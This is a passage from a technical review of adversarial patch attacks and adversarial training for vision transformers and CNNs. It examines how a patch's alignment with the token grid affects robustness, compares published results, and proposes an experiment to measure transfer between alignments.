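| 50 | (7, 7) | 20% | 41% | 64% |

*STRAP-ViT* tests single patches 40 to 50 pixels wide. Two tokens cannot cover half of any of these patches, and four cannot cover half of a 50-pixel patch even when it is aligned with the grid. Misalignment also makes each repair alter more of the original photograph. For a 16-pixel patch centred on a grid intersection, changing all four tokens also alters 768 clean pixels. Those clean pixels may also make the tokens look less unusual, and so harder to detect.

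The reported results are very good. On ViT-B/16, a 40-pixel patch reduced accuracy to 3.6%, and the defence restored it to 78.8%, compared with 80.5% on clean images. But the tables contain errors. One lists an accuracy of 100.3%, and the results for two, three and four patches under one attack method are the same as the single-patch results under a different method.

An attacker who knows the defence can also make the patch look more ordinary. *STRAP-ViT* tests an attacker who keeps the patch's score below the highest score in the clean image and prepares the patch for the random operations. Accuracy fell by up to 15% from the clean baseline. The test did not vary the grid offset, although an attacker could do so to mix the patch with clean pixels and lower its score further.

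## Does adversarial training on one alignment protect against the other?

As of October 2026, no one appears to have published a test of whether a vision transformer trained on patches of one alignment resists patches of the other. The nearest evidence comes from models trained against small changes to the whole image. Croce and Hein attacked three of these models with patches of both alignments, and their results show how much alignment matters after that kind of training. They are much weaker evidence about training on patches, where the choice of placements could itself leave a gap in protection.

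### Three whole-image-trained models under both kinds of patch

The three models had all gone through whole-image adversarial training with a limit of 4/255 per colour value. Croce and Hein searched the aligned placements and the grid intersections as they had for the normally trained models, again on 1,000 ImageNet images. Robust accuracy, in percent, was as follows:

| Placement of the patch | DeiT-S | XCiT-S | ResNet-50 |
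|---|---|---|---|
| Aligned | 24.7 | 20.4 | 15.3 |
| Misaligned (centred on an intersection) | 22.5 | 20.1 | 17.4 |
| Worst case over both | 21.4 | 18.7 | 14.5 |

Whole-image training clearly helps against patches of either alignment. Without it, worst-case accuracy was zero for DeiT-S, 4.1% for XCiT-S and 1.2% for ResNet-50. In two of the three trained models, the difference between aligned and misaligned patches is larger than chance would easily produce. No single trend holds across all three, which is consistent with Croce and Hein seeing no clear trend.

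Turning the percentages back into images, as with the normally trained XCiT-S, makes this visible. On DeiT-S, 247 images withstood the aligned patches and 214 withstood both (the worst-case row), so 33 images fell only to misaligned patches. The same subtraction gives the other counts:

| Images out of 1,000 | DeiT-S | XCiT-S | ResNet-50 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Withstood both | 214 | 187 | 145 |
| Fell only to misaligned patches | 33 | 17 | 8 |
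| Fell only to aligned patches | 11 | 14 | 29 |
| Wrong under both | 742 | 782 | 818 |

(The last row includes images that the model gets wrong without any attack, about 336 of them for DeiT-S.)

If the two placements were equally effective, a split at least as uneven as 33 to 11 would occur about once in 800 tests, and one at least as uneven as 8 to 29 about once in 1,300. So misaligned patches did more harm to DeiT-S, aligned patches did more harm to ResNet-50, and neither difference looks like a result of which images Croce and Hein happened to sample. The XCiT-S split of 17 to 14 is consistent with chance.

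ResNet-50 has no tokens, so tokens cannot explain its 21-image difference. Something else about the two sets of placements must matter, and it could matter on DeiT-S too. One possibility is that moving every patch eight pixels down and across changes which features of the photographed object it covers. Croce and Hein's loss maps show that, on the adversarially trained models, patches do most damage where they cover the features that identify the class. The aligned set also has slightly more placements and slightly greater reach, which may contribute to the ResNet-50 result but works against the DeiT-S result.

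ResNet-50 is also an imperfect control because it shrinks its feature map in stages. By the last stage, neighbouring positions are 32 pixels apart in the image, so a patch at offset (8, 8) is aligned differently with them than a patch at (0, 0).

The other possibility is that DeiT-S has a real grid effect. If the ResNet-50 result reflects a general difference between the two sets of placements, aligned patches should have had a similar 21-image advantage on DeiT-S. Misaligned patches had a 22-image advantage, so the grid would account for a difference of 43 images, or 4.3 percentage points. But this calculation assumes that position affects both models equally, and earlier tests on normally trained models suggest that it doesn't. In those tests, patches near the centre worked best against ResNets, while DeiT was about equally weak everywhere. XCiT-S doesn't support a grid effect either. It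 has the same 16-pixel tokens but a net difference of only three images, though its convolutions may blur the grid lines.

The counts show that DeiT-S and ResNet-50 respond differently to where the patch goes, but not why, and they cover only one trained network of each kind. Croce and Hein trained a second ResNet-50 and attacked it the same way, but they published only its worst-case figure. Separate figures for the two alignments would show whether aligned patches are more effective because of the architecture or because of one training run.

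Before whole-image adversarial training, aligned patches reached much higher loss than misaligned ones on DeiT-S. After it, the loss maps no longer show this difference, and misaligned patches break more images. If this change is real, it may be because the training limits how much any one token can disturb the model, so an attacker gains more from a misaligned patch that disturbs four. Training on aligned patches might have the same effect more strongly, leaving the model most vulnerable at the intersections between tokens. This is a guess from a single network, but it is a possible risk of training only on aligned patches.

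### Small changes everywhere and large changes in one place

Results from whole-image adversarial training don't establish what patch training would do, because whole-image training never includes tokens whose contents an attacker has replaced, in whole or in part. Any resistance to patches it produces is a side effect. Patch training does include replaced content, but only at particular places, and the model could become resistant only there.

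The side effect is also limited. Fu and colleagues trained DeiT-Ti with a fast, low-compute form of whole-image adversarial training and then attacked complete tokens. The table shows robust accuracy in percent, and its top row gives the size of the changes allowed in training.

| Attack | No adversarial training | 2/255 | 4/255 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Whole image, changes up to 2/255 | 0.08 | 40.06 | 41.83 |
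| One token | 4.01 | 19.75 | 22.48 |
| Two tokens | 0.12 | 5.85 | 6.25 |
| Four tokens | 0 | 0.52 | 0.72 |

Training at 4/255 added about 42 points against the whole-image attack and 18 against the one-token attack. Doubling the limit from 2/255 to 4/255 added less than three points against one token, so training with larger perturbations seems to be a slow way to gain patch robustness. Almost no robustness remains when the attacker controls four tokens, so a model can resist an attack on one token reasonably well and still fail when several are attacked together. All these attacks cover whole tokens, so the results don't show how well the model resists misaligned patches.

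### What goes into the training set of placements

For an image x and a set of allowed placements M, let V(M) be the highest loss that the training attack can reach by choosing a mask m from M and the patch's contents p:

$$V(M)=\max_{m\in M}\ \max_{p}\ L\big(f_\theta((1-m)\odot x+m\odot p),\,y\big)$$

For a 16-pixel patch on a 224-pixel image, M could be the 196 aligned placements, the 169 intersections, or all 43,681 positions. Call the three sets M_A, M_I and M_all. Since M_all contains both of the smaller sets,

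$$V(M_{\text{all}})\ \ge\ \max\{V(M_A),\,V(M_I)\}$$

A model with low loss at every position therefore has low loss at the aligned positions and at the intersections. No such inequality links M_A to M_I, so low loss at one alignment does not guarantee low loss at the other.

The guarantee for M_all holds only if the training attack finds the true maximum, and searching 43,681 positions for every training image is infeasible. A practical program would try a few random positions instead. Very few would be exactly aligned, but about 3.7% of random positions are within one pixel of alignment in both directions, where a patch still covers most of a token's pixels.

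A team could also train on aligned patches without meaning to. Shao notes that attacks on vision transformers commonly replace some of the model's input squares, and adversarial training that uses such an attack also aligns its patches with those squares.

The stride of a position search can have the same effect. To avoid testing every position, an attacker may start from the upper-left corner of the image and move the patch a fixed number of pixels at a time, which is the stride. The table shows the positions that would be tested at each stride with a 16-pixel patch.

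| Stride in pixels | Placements | Aligned | On intersections | Different grid offsets, out of 256 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 43,681 | 196 | 169 | 256 |
| 2 | 11,025 | 196 | 169 | 64 |
| 5 | 1,764 | 9 | 9 | 256 |
| 8 | 729 | 196 | 169 | 4 |
| 16 | 196 | 196 | 0 | 1 |

With a stride of 16, the positions of a 16-pixel patch tile the image without overlap, but on a ViT they are all aligned with the token grid. A stride of 5 is much safer because 5 and 16 have no common factor, so the search covers every offset from the grid.

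### Training on adversarial rectangles

The best-documented form of patch adversarial training happens to use a stride of 5. In *Defending Against Physically Realizable Attacks on Image Classification*, Wu, Tong and Vorobeychik (2019) wanted to make classifiers withstand attacks such as printed eyeglass frames and stickers on stop signs. They trained on a simpler stand-in, a rectangle whose contents and position are both chosen adversarially. They worked only with CNNs, but their procedure would run unchanged on a transformer.

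The attack slides a plain grey rectangle over the image and finds the position where it raises the loss most. It then optimises the pixels inside the rectangle at that position. A faster version first adds up the squared gradients inside each candidate rectangle and tries the grey rectangle only at the 30 highest-scoring positions (10 for small images). The stride was 5 pixels on 224-pixel photographs of faces and 2 pixels on 32-pixel traffic signs.

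On the face images, Wu and colleagues then tested square patches at random positions. Each patch had to push many different photographs towards one chosen person. Accuracy, in percent, depended on how much of the image the patch covered:

| Training | 5% of the image | 10% | 15% | 20% | 25% |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Ordinary | 80.69 | 41.21 | 19.41 | 9.76 | 5.75 |
| Whole-image adversarial, up to 16/255 | 48.26 | 34.38 | 28.85 | 23.54 | 19.02 |
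| Adversarial rectangles, 70×70 | 98.37 | 97.29 | 96.53 | 63.23 | 44.14 |
| Adversarial rectangles, 100×50 | 98.72 | 97.83 | 97.18 | 81.24 | 24.19 |

Whole-image training made the smaller patches more harmful than no adversarial training did, and it helped only against patches covering at least 15% of the image. Training on rectangles that cover about 10% of the image nearly removed the threat from patches of up to 15%, but protection dropped quickly beyond that size. The high figures are partly due to an easy test, in which the model had only ten people to tell apart and the attack did not tailor its patch to each photograph. They can't be compared with the roughly 20% that Croce and Hein measured on ImageNet. The contrast between the rows still shows that the results of whole-image training are a poor guide to what patch training achieves.

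The training also carried over to attacks of a different shape. On 40 images of stop signs, an attack with several small stickers left an ordinary model with 25% accuracy after 1,000 steps and the best model trained against whole-image attacks with 42.5%. A model trained on single 7×7 rectangles kept 90.5%. The shape of the training rectangle had some effect, as training on 10×5 rectangles with the same number of attack steps gave 82.5%. On faces, changing the rectangle's dimensions made little difference against the eyeglass frames.

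So a CNN can learn from one kind of patch to resist another. This is only weak evidence that protection would transfer between alignments in a ViT, because a CNN, unlike a ViT, applies the same filters at every offset.

Repeating this training on a ViT with the original rectangles would not answer the alignment question either, because nearly every training image would contain both fully and partly replaced tokens. Neither a 70×70 nor a 100×50 pixel rectangle can line up with a 16-pixel grid on all sides. In any position, the square covers at least nine whole tokens and the longer rectangle at least ten, and both partly cover others.

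The grey rectangle could also pick the wrong position on a transformer. It finds where hiding pixels removes the most information. If aligned patches are dangerous because an optimised token draws attention to itself, a grey rectangle would not detect this, since it is not optimised to draw attention. A ViT version of the procedure should optimise the patch for at least a few steps at each position before choosing one.

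### Training transformers on corrupted tokens

*Improving Robustness of Vision Transformers by Reducing Sensitivity to Patch Corruptions* (Guo, Stutz and Schiele, CVPR 2023) presents a method close to aligned-only training. It replaces whole tokens with random noise and trains the transformer to compute nearly the same internal features as it does for the clean image.

A small second network C picks the tokens to replace, by default 10% of them, or about 20 in a 14×14 grid. It consists of a 16×16 convolution, a fully connected layer and a threshold, so it can select only complete tokens. The two networks train against each other:

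$$\min_{F}\max_{C}\ \mathbb{E}_x\left[L_{\text{CE}}(x)+\lambda\,\frac{1}{K}\sum_{l=1}^{K}\lVert F_l(x)-F_l(\hat{x})\rVert^2\right]$$

Here F is the transformer, F_l(x) denotes its features at layer l, K is the number of layers, x̂ is the image with replaced tokens, and λ is 0.005. C searches for the tokens whose replacement changes the features most, and F is trained to reduce that change. The classification loss uses only the clean image.

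Guo and colleagues choose the position of the noise adversarially but keep the noise itself random to save time. Random noise is a usable substitute for an optimised attack, but a weaker one. In the one photograph they use to illustrate this, with a tenth of the tokens altered, the model's confidence in the correct class fell from 63.8% to 17.3% with random noise, and to 3.1% when they instead optimised the pixels with five gradient steps.

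On ImageNet-C, a set of photographs with noise, blur and similar damage, training with randomly chosen tokens lowered a standard measure of error from 46.1 to 45.6, while training with tokens chosen using C lowered it to 44.5. ImageNet-C tests natural damage, not adversarial patches, but the result suggests that the placements used in training affect what a transformer learns.

Guo and colleagues also report that their method gives better accuracy under Patch-Fool than whole-image adversarial training, with much less computation needed for training. The accuracies they plot for Patch-Fool all lie between 66% and 75%. In contrast, Fu and colleagues' single-token attack reduced the accuracy of an undefended DeiT-B to about 22%. Either Guo and colleagues' base model, a hybrid of attention and convolution, is far more robust, or their attack was much weaker. The method's protection against aligned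 patches is uncertain until someone tests it with a full-strength attack. The main paper doesn't test it against misaligned patches.

### Work from 2025 and 2026

Two recent papers are relevant to this question but do not answer it. *Model-agnostic Adversarial Attack and Defense for Vision-Language-Action Models* (2025) fine-tunes the visual encoder of a robot-control model on adversarial patches. Each training round improves the same patch over several steps, then updates the encoder. The patch is periodically restarted from random noise, presumably to stop the encoder from adapting to a single pattern. The algorithm's inputs include step sizes, a restart interval and the number of attack steps, but no set of patch placements to vary.

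In *The Unseen Adversaries*, Kumar and Agarwal (2026) train on some patches and test on others, but they vary the patches' design, not their alignment, and they train a detector. The detector uses features from an existing ViT or from VGG16, an older CNN, to decide whether an image contains a patch. On average, VGG16 features worked better on designs the detector had seen in training, while ViT features worked better on unseen designs. The method that scores best on the patches it trained with may therefore not be the best on new ones, and the same could happen with placements.

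Defences such as *STRAP-ViT* leave the model's weights alone, so the training question does not arise for them.

### Reasons to expect transfer

What follows is reasoning, not measurement. The best argument for transfer starts from what a patch can do to one token. Let **u** be the token's 768 colour values in the original photograph and **p** the attacker's values. Let D be a diagonal matrix with a one for each value that the patch covers and zeros elsewhere. The attack then shifts the token's vector by

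$$\Delta\mathbf{t}=(\mathbf{p}-\mathbf{u})\,D\,\mathbf{E}$$

For an aligned patch, D is the identity matrix. At offset (8, 8), D keeps a quarter of the values. An attacker with an aligned patch can copy the photograph's own pixels into the other three-quarters and produce exactly the same shift. An aligned patch can therefore do anything to a token that a misaligned patch can. A model that withstands every aligned patch also withstands any one quarter of a misaligned patch on its own.

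All tokens share **E**, so what the model learns in **E** about harmful patterns at one position applies at every other. Training on adversarial patches also discourages the model from depending heavily on any one part of the image, which should help wherever the patch falls.

Aligned training doesn't include attacks that change several tokens at once. How much this matters depends on how the model limits the damage. Suppose that, in the earlier simplified attention calculation with 197 tokens, training limits a fully controlled token to a score 3 above the others. That token gets about 9% of the attention weight. If controlling a quarter of a token's pixels gives a quarter of that lead, the four tokens under a misaligned patch get about 4% in total, and the protection carries over. If it gives the full lead, they get about 29%, and the protection doesn't carry over.

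Training only on aligned patches could in principle cover every offset if those patches were 32 pixels wide. A 16-pixel patch never touches more than a 2×2 block of tokens, so it always fits inside an aligned 32-pixel patch. A model that withstood every pattern in all 169 positions of such a block would therefore withstand every 16-pixel patch at all 43,681 positions. But the attacker in training would control four whole tokens, and Fu and colleagues' whole-image-trained DeiT-Ti kept less than 1% accuracy against a four-token attack. (The four tokens in their attack were chosen separately, which makes it somewhat stronger than one confined to a block.) Training against such a strong attack might reduce ordinary accuracy too much to be useful.

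### Reasons to doubt it

The main worry, again based on reasoning, is that the model learns a shortcut. In aligned-only training, every attacked token consists entirely of adversarial pixels, and every other token is entirely natural. A transformer could learn to recognise tokens with no natural content and give them little weight. At an intersection, each of the four tokens has 64 adversarial pixels and 192 natural ones, with the edge of the patch running through it. These tokens are more like natural ones than the attacked tokens in training were, so the model may give them too much weight.

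How likely the model is to learn the shortcut of ignoring odd-looking tokens depends on the training attack. A strong attack would make the patch look more natural, so the shortcut would fail and the model would have to learn something better. An attack of only a few steps leaves the patch close to noise, so the shortcut keeps working. The shortcut always works against unoptimised random noise, as in Guo and colleagues' method, so protection from that kind of training is the least likely to extend to misaligned patches.

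Training only on patches at token intersections covers cases where four tokens are partly replaced, but never one where the attacker fully controls a token. An aligned patch can push a token's vector in directions that changing a quarter of its pixels cannot, so this training leaves out some of the largest shifts. Neither set of attacks contains the other, and protection may well transfer better in one direction than the other.

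Another reason for caution is that adversarial training can transfer poorly between other kinds of attack. Croce and Hein tested a ResNet-50 trained against a whole-image attack that limits the largest change. It kept 36.7% accuracy under that attack, but only 3.1% under one that limits the sum of all changes. Two alignments of the same square are much more alike than those two attacks, so the drop should be smaller. Partial transfer seems most likely, but the loss could range from negligible to most of the benefit.

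### An experiment that would decide the question

The experiment needs a DeiT-S and a ResNet-50 trained with the same recipe. Three copies of each model undergo patch adversarial training, one with aligned placements, one with intersections and one with all pixel positions. Testing every resulting model on both aligned and misaligned patches gives twelve robust accuracies. Each architecture also needs a baseline trained for equally long without patches.

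The three training sets differ greatly in size, but the attacker must not spend more effort on a larger one. Drawing the same number of positions for each image, say eight, and running the same number of attack steps at each would keep the effort equal. The all-pixel set should leave out the 365 placements at offsets (0, 0) and (8, 8), which are less than 1% of the set, so that both test alignments are new to the model.

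In testing, the comparison should also remove the differences in position that make Croce and Hein's results hard to interpret. Each intersection touches four tokens. Pairing each intersection with one of its tokens, chosen at random, gives two sets of equal size. The patches in each pair lie eight pixels apart in each direction, and the random choice avoids an overall shift towards one corner. For each model, the attack should optimise a new patch at both positions in each pair, using the margin loss and the same number of steps. It should omit the screening round, which could favour one alignment. With twenty pairs per image and 500 steps per placement, each alignment would take 10,000 steps per image, about half as many as Croce and Hein's search used.

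Let R(t, a) be the robust accuracy of a model trained on placements t and tested on alignment a, where A stands for aligned, I for intersections and 0 for no patch training. The share of the protection that carries over from aligned training to misaligned patches is

$$T_{A\to I}=\frac{R(A,I)-R(0,I)}{R(I,I)-R(0,I)}$$

A value of one means aligned training protects the intersections as well as training on them would, and zero means it doesn't protect them at all. Swapping A and I gives the transfer in the other direction.

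A second quantity measures how far each model specialises in its own training placements:

$$G=\big[R(A,A)-R(A,I)\big]-\big[R(I,A)-R(I,I)\big]$$

If one alignment is easier to withstand, that advantage appears in both brackets and cancels. Suppose the aligned-trained DeiT-S keeps 40% accuracy on aligned patches and 30% on misaligned ones, while the intersection-trained one keeps 25% and 38%. With a baseline near zero, aligned training gives about 79% of the protection that intersection training gives against misaligned patches, and intersection training gives about 63% of the protection that aligned training gives against aligned ones. G is 23 points. A similar G on ResNet-50 would mean that models specialise in the positions they train on whether or not they have tokens. Only the amount by which G is larger on DeiT-S would count as an effect of the grid.

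The results should include, for each model, how many images are successfully attacked only by aligned patches and how many only by misaligned ones. These counts give the uncertainty of the difference between the two alignments. Croce and Hein's DeiT-S had 44 such images in 1,000, so the standard error of its 2.2-point difference is about 0.7 points. With 2,000 images it would be about 0.5. Paired counts don't capture the variation between training runs, so each model needs at least three runs with different random starts, or 18 patch-trained models in all.

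If the transfer from aligned training is close to one, teams could keep training on patches aligned to whole tokens, which existing attack code makes easy. A low value on DeiT-S alone would mean that a defence tested only on the grid could fail if the attacker moved the patch by half a token. Until the transfer is measured, drawing training positions at random from all pixels is the more sensible default, because a patch takes the same compute to optimise at any offset.

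## Are adversarially trained transformers safer than convolutional networks at unseen placements?

Neither transformers nor convolutional networks are reliably safer at unseen placements. A model given only whole-image adversarial training has not been trained on patches, so every placement is unseen. In the broadest comparison of such models, a transformer resists patches better than the ResNets do, but a modern CNN does equally well. In another comparison, a small transformer and a small ResNet are about equally robust to one patch, but the transformer is weaker against several. The two kinds of model do differ in how much a patch's position matters, even before adversarial training.

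### Corners and centres

The supplement to *Are Vision Transformers Robust to Patch-wise Perturbations?* (Gu et al.) maps the fooling rate at each of the 196 aligned positions for an undefended DeiT-S and an undefended ResNet-50. The averages below, in percent, come from those two maps.

| Positions | DeiT-S | ResNet-50 |
|---|---|---|
| Four corners | 66.0 | 15.0 |
| All 52 along the border | 61.7 | 27.3 |
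| Central 4×4 block | 72.6 | 42.2 |
| Lowest and highest single position | 42 and 78 | 9 and 48 |

The two models differ less in these numbers than in Gu and colleagues' description, which has even rates on DeiT and a weak centre on ResNet. The central block is 11 points more vulnerable than the border on DeiT-S, close to the 15 points on ResNet-50. The difference between the models is clearest in the corners, where a patch works slightly better than average on DeiT-S but only half as well as average on ResNet-50.

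ImageNet photographs usually have their main object in the middle, which could make the centre the weakest area on any architecture. To check this, Gu and colleagues attacked ResNet-18 on photographs with the object in a corner. The fooling rate was still higher in the central block (55.8%) than along the border (44.4%). For DeiT-Ti, the two rates were close even on photographs with the object exactly in the middle, at 76.6% in the central block and 72.5% along the border. Gu and colleagues conclude that the pattern comes from the architecture.

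A difference between opposite sides of the maps also supports them. Excluding the corners, patches on ResNet-18 succeeded about 51% of the time along one side of the image and 39% along the opposite side. On ordinary photographs, ResNet-50 shows a difference in the same direction (34% and 23%), but DeiT-S shows almost none on the same photographs (60% and 61%), which suggests that the positions of the objects may not explain it.

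Fu and colleagues provide independent evidence that position matters more on CNNs. They attacked one token-sized square chosen at random, and then one chosen for its influence. Robust accuracy, in percent, was as follows:

| Model | Random square | Influential square | Difference |
|---|---|---|---|
| DeiT-Ti | 5.21 | 4.01 | 1.20 |
| DeiT-S | 7.41 | 6.25 | 1.16 |
| DeiT-B | 24.76 | 22.12 | 2.64 |
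| ResNet-18 | 20.43 | 12.66 | 7.77 |
| ResNet-50 | 31.57 | 24.00 | 7.57 |
| ResNet-152 | 32.09 | 22.64 | 9.45 |

The two smaller DeiTs already had such low accuracy that they could not lose much more, but DeiT-B started with higher accuracy than ResNet-18 and still lost only a third as much. Testing with the patch in a random place therefore overstates a CNN's robustness more than a transformer's.

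These patterns may not survive adversarial training, since Croce and Hein's loss maps of trained models follow the object on both architectures.

### Seven models trained on whole-image changes

Croce and Hein attacked seven models, all trained against whole-image changes of up to 4/255. The table gives the percentage of 1,000 images that each model still classified correctly. The patch column shows the worst case over aligned and misaligned patches, and the last column is for a two-pixel-wide frame around the edge of the image.

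| Model | No attack | Whole-image attack | Patch | Patch result as a share of clean accuracy | Frame |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| ConvNeXt-T | 70.7 | 46.2 | 21.9 | 31% | 18.7 |
| DeiT-S | 66.4 | 35.6 | 21.4 | 32% | 25.8 |
| XCiT-S | 72.8 | 41.7 | 18.7 | 26% | 21.6 |
| ResNet-50, modified | 69.9 | 44.0 | 17.1 | 24% | 20.8 |
| WideResNet-50-2 | 69.2 | 38.2 | 16.4 | 24% | 19.7 |
| ResNet-50, retrained | 68.9 | 36.7 | 16.3 | 24% | 24.3 |
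| ResNet-50, earlier version | 68.2 | 36.7 | 14.5 | 21% | 19.7 |

The CNN ConvNeXt-T and the transformer DeiT-S are tied under patches, differing by five of the 1,000 images. They remain tied after allowing for DeiT-S's clean accuracy, which is the lowest of the seven models. Each patch figure has a standard error of a little over one point, so DeiT-S's lead of five to seven points over the standard ResNets is unlikely to be due to sampling error. High clean accuracy is not a reliable guide to patch robustness, since XCiT-S has the highest clean accuracy but ranks third under patches.

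The models come from several groups with different training recipes, but Croce and Hein trained three of them in nearly the same way: ConvNeXt-T, the modified ResNet-50 and the retrained ResNet-50. ConvNeXt-T leads the retrained ResNet-50 by 5.6 points, so changing the design of a CNN can matter about as much as replacing a ResNet with a DeiT. The modified ResNet-50, which has separate input squares and depth-wise convolutions, gains only 0.8 points over the retrained one, so most of ConvNeXt's advantage must come from its other changes, such as the number of blocks in each stage and the type of normalization. Croce and Hein did not test these changes one at a time under patches.

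ConvNeXt-T and DeiT-S tie against square patches, but against a two-pixel frame DeiT-S does best and ConvNeXt-T worst. The frame contains 1,776 pixels, about seven times as many as a 16×16 patch. It touches all 52 border tokens but replaces at most 60 of the 256 pixels in any of them. Training matters here too, because the two ResNet-50s differ by 4.6 points, while DeiT-S leads the better of them by only 1.5.

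Transformers have a larger advantage when the attacker can change 100 single pixels anywhere in the image. DeiT-S kept 24.5% accuracy and XCiT-S 20.8%, compared with 16.4% for ConvNeXt-T and between 5% and 7% for the standard ResNets. Fu and colleagues had similarly found that an undefended DeiT-S was the more robust model when the altered pixels were few or widely scattered. So the advantage of adversarially trained transformers depends on how the attacker's pixels are arranged, and a solid square is one of the less favourable arrangements for them.

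### How much the training recipe explains

In *Are Transformers More Robust Than CNNs?*, Bai, Mei and colleagues (2021) trained the DeiT-S and the earlier version of ResNet-50 that appear in Croce and Hein's comparison, to test the architectures on equal terms. After whole-image adversarial training, the ResNet-50 kept 26.4% accuracy under AutoAttack, a standard collection of strong whole-image attacks, and DeiT-S kept 35.5%. The ResNet also reached 35.5% when they replaced its ReLU activation, which has a sharp corner at zero, with GELU, the smooth function that DeiT uses.

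Croce and Hein almost certainly used the GELU version, because their ResNet-50 kept 36.7% accuracy under whole-image attack. The two models are therefore about equally robust to the whole-image attacks they trained on, but under patch attacks DeiT-S keeps 21.4% accuracy and ResNet-50 keeps 14.5%. No other published pair gives better evidence that whole-image training protects a transformer against patches more than it protects a ResNet.

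However, Bai and colleagues could not give the two models identical training. They trained DeiT-S on photographs altered by three augmentation methods, RandAugment, MixUp and CutMix. Applying these at full strength from the start made adversarial training collapse, with about 4% robust accuracy. Phasing them in over the first ten epochs raised that to about 44%. Strong augmentation made adversarial training unstable on ResNet-50, so they trained the ResNet without strong augmentation.

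CutMix could matter a lot for patches because it pastes a rectangle from one training photograph into another, so the model learns to cope with foreign rectangles in many places. Bai and colleagues measured its effect on models without adversarial training. They used Texture Patch Attack, which pastes four patches from a dictionary of textures over at most 10% of the image and adjusts their pattern to cause an error.

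| Model | Augmentation | Accuracy under texture patches (%) |
|---|---|---|
| ResNet-50 | None | 19.7 |
| ResNet-50 | RandAugment | 24.3 |
| ResNet-50 | MixUp | 31.5 |
| ResNet-50 | CutMix | 49.1 |
| ResNet-50 | RandAugment and CutMix | 52.4 |
| ResNet-50 | All three | 48.6 |
| DeiT-S | All three | 47.7 |

With the same augmentation, a 28-point gap between the architectures shrank to less than one point. CutMix alone accounted for nearly all of the change. When the attacker could place ten patches, the best ResNet-50 kept 34.5% accuracy, 5.6 points more than DeiT-S.

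This seems to conflict with the results of Gu and colleagues, who also trained both architectures with the same recipe but found that one patch fooled DeiT-S twice as often as it fooled ResNet-50. But the attacks are very different. Texture patches can cover about twenty times the area of one token and still leave half of the images correctly classified. Because they aren't optimised pixel by pixel, they resemble ordinary damage, which DeiT withstands well. Bai and colleagues' result shows that augmentation can change patch robustness by tens of points, but not that the two architectures are equally robust to an optimised patch.

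Part of DeiT-S's 6.9-point lead over ResNet-50 after adversarial training may therefore come from CutMix. The size of that part is unknown because Bai and colleagues ran no patch attacks on their adversarially trained models. CutMix is probably not essential for reaching DeiT-S's level, because ConvNeXt-T also reached it and Croce and Hein considered heavy augmentation unnecessary for adversarial training.

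### A small transformer against a small ResNet

In an appendix, Fu and colleagues gave DeiT-Ti and ResNet-18 whole-image adversarial training at 4/255 and attacked both with Patch-Fool. Accuracy, in percent, was as follows:

| Tokens attacked | DeiT-Ti | ResNet-18 |
|---|---|---|
| 0 | 66.35 | 60.13 |
| 1 | 22.48 | 23.48 |
| 2 | 6.25 | 11.58 |
| 3 | 2.64 | 6.09 |
| 4 | 0.72 | 2.69 |

DeiT-Ti is more accurate than the convolutional network, both without an attack and under whole-image changes of up to 2/255 (41.83% against 37.18%). Fu and colleagues conclude that it is still more vulnerable to patches. The evidence for this is weak for a single patch. If they used 2,500 images, as in their main tests, the one-point difference is well within chance. The 5.3-point gap with two tokens under attack is too large to be due to chance.

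Adversarial training helped the transformer more than the CNN, reducing the difference under one attacked token from 8.7 points to one point. Croce and Hein's results also suggest this, because their undefended DeiT-S and ResNet-50 both had almost no accuracy left under patches, while the trained DeiT-S did better than the trained ResNet-50. It is still unexplained why the transformer has a clear lead in the larger pair and none in the smaller.

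Model size does not obviously explain this. Without adversarial training, larger DeiTs resist Patch-Fool better than smaller ones, but ResNet-50 also resists it better than ResNet-18. DeiT-S trails ResNet-50 by 17.8 points, about twice as much as DeiT-Ti trails ResNet-18. These figures don't suggest that the larger transformer would be the one to overtake its convolutional counterpart.

Both groups used a fast training procedure with single-step attacks. Fu and colleagues don't mention changing ResNet-18's activation function. If it kept the usual ReLU, switching to GELU would probably have made it stronger, so the activation function cannot explain why ResNet-18 did so well. Fu and colleagues also don't say which augmentation they used. If DeiT-Ti trained without CutMix, it could have lacked some of the advantage that DeiT-S had.

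The Patch-Fool attack is a more likely cause. Croce and Hein's stronger attack removed most of the lead that the undefended ResNet-50 had over DeiT-S under Patch-Fool. Patch-Fool evidently misses many patches that would fool a ResNet, and it could have missed such patches on the adversarially trained ResNet-18 too.

Patch-Fool also fixes the patch's position before optimising the patch, whereas Croce and Hein's search tries every position. The ResNet rates vary more with position, so a poor choice of position weakens an attack more against a ResNet. A weaker attack and a less thorough choice of position would both make ResNet-18 look more robust than it is, and together they may explain most of the disagreement. Running Croce and Hein's search on both small models would test this. The search should also cover two or more patches at once, because ResNet-18's lead was clear only with multiple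 patches and Croce and Hein used a single patch.

### Robustness to other unseen attacks

Several larger comparisons of adversarially trained models include no patches but do include other attacks that the models were not trained on. *Exploring the Relationship between Architectural Design and Adversarially Robust Generalization* (Liu, Tang and colleagues, 2022) trained 20 architectures on CIFAR-10 against attacks that can change every pixel value in the image by up to 8/255. The models were then tested on that attack and on attacks that limit the total change to the image (ℓ1) or the square root of the summed squared changes (ℓ2).

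On the familiar attack, CNNs did best, with WideResNet scoring 55.2% compared with 46.5% for PVTv2, a transformer that works at several scales. In worst-case accuracy over all the attacks, PVTv2 came first with 33.5%, while a plain ViT had 29.2%, WideResNet 20.9% and ResNet 14.3%. But the families overlap a good deal. VGG, an older CNN, scored 25.3%, slightly above the transformer Swin, and CvT, a transformer with convolutional layers, scored lowest, at 8.8%.

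Liu and colleagues attribute the transformers' advantage to sparse weights, meaning that many of their weights are close to zero. Their theory concerns a linear classifier whose weights have an ℓp norm of at most Θ. Adversarial training can raise its Rademacher complexity, a measure of how easily a set of models fits random labels, by up to

$$\frac{\epsilon\,\Theta\, d^{\,1-1/p}}{\sqrt{n}}$$

where ε is the largest change per input value, d the number of input values and n the number of training images. High complexity means a greater risk that robustness in training will not carry over to new cases. When p is 1, the factor containing d equals one, so the term no longer grows with image size, and a limit on the ℓ1 norm tends to produce sparse weights. PVTv2 did have unusually sparse weights. But the step from a linear classifier to a deep network is a long one, and attention can't be essential,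 since MLP-Mixer scored 27.4% without it, more than any CNN in the test.

These rankings predict robustness to patches poorly. In Croce and Hein's tests, the modified ResNet-50 kept 34.3% accuracy under an ℓ2 attack, 15 points more than the retrained one's 19.2%. Under patches, the same design change improved accuracy by less than one point.

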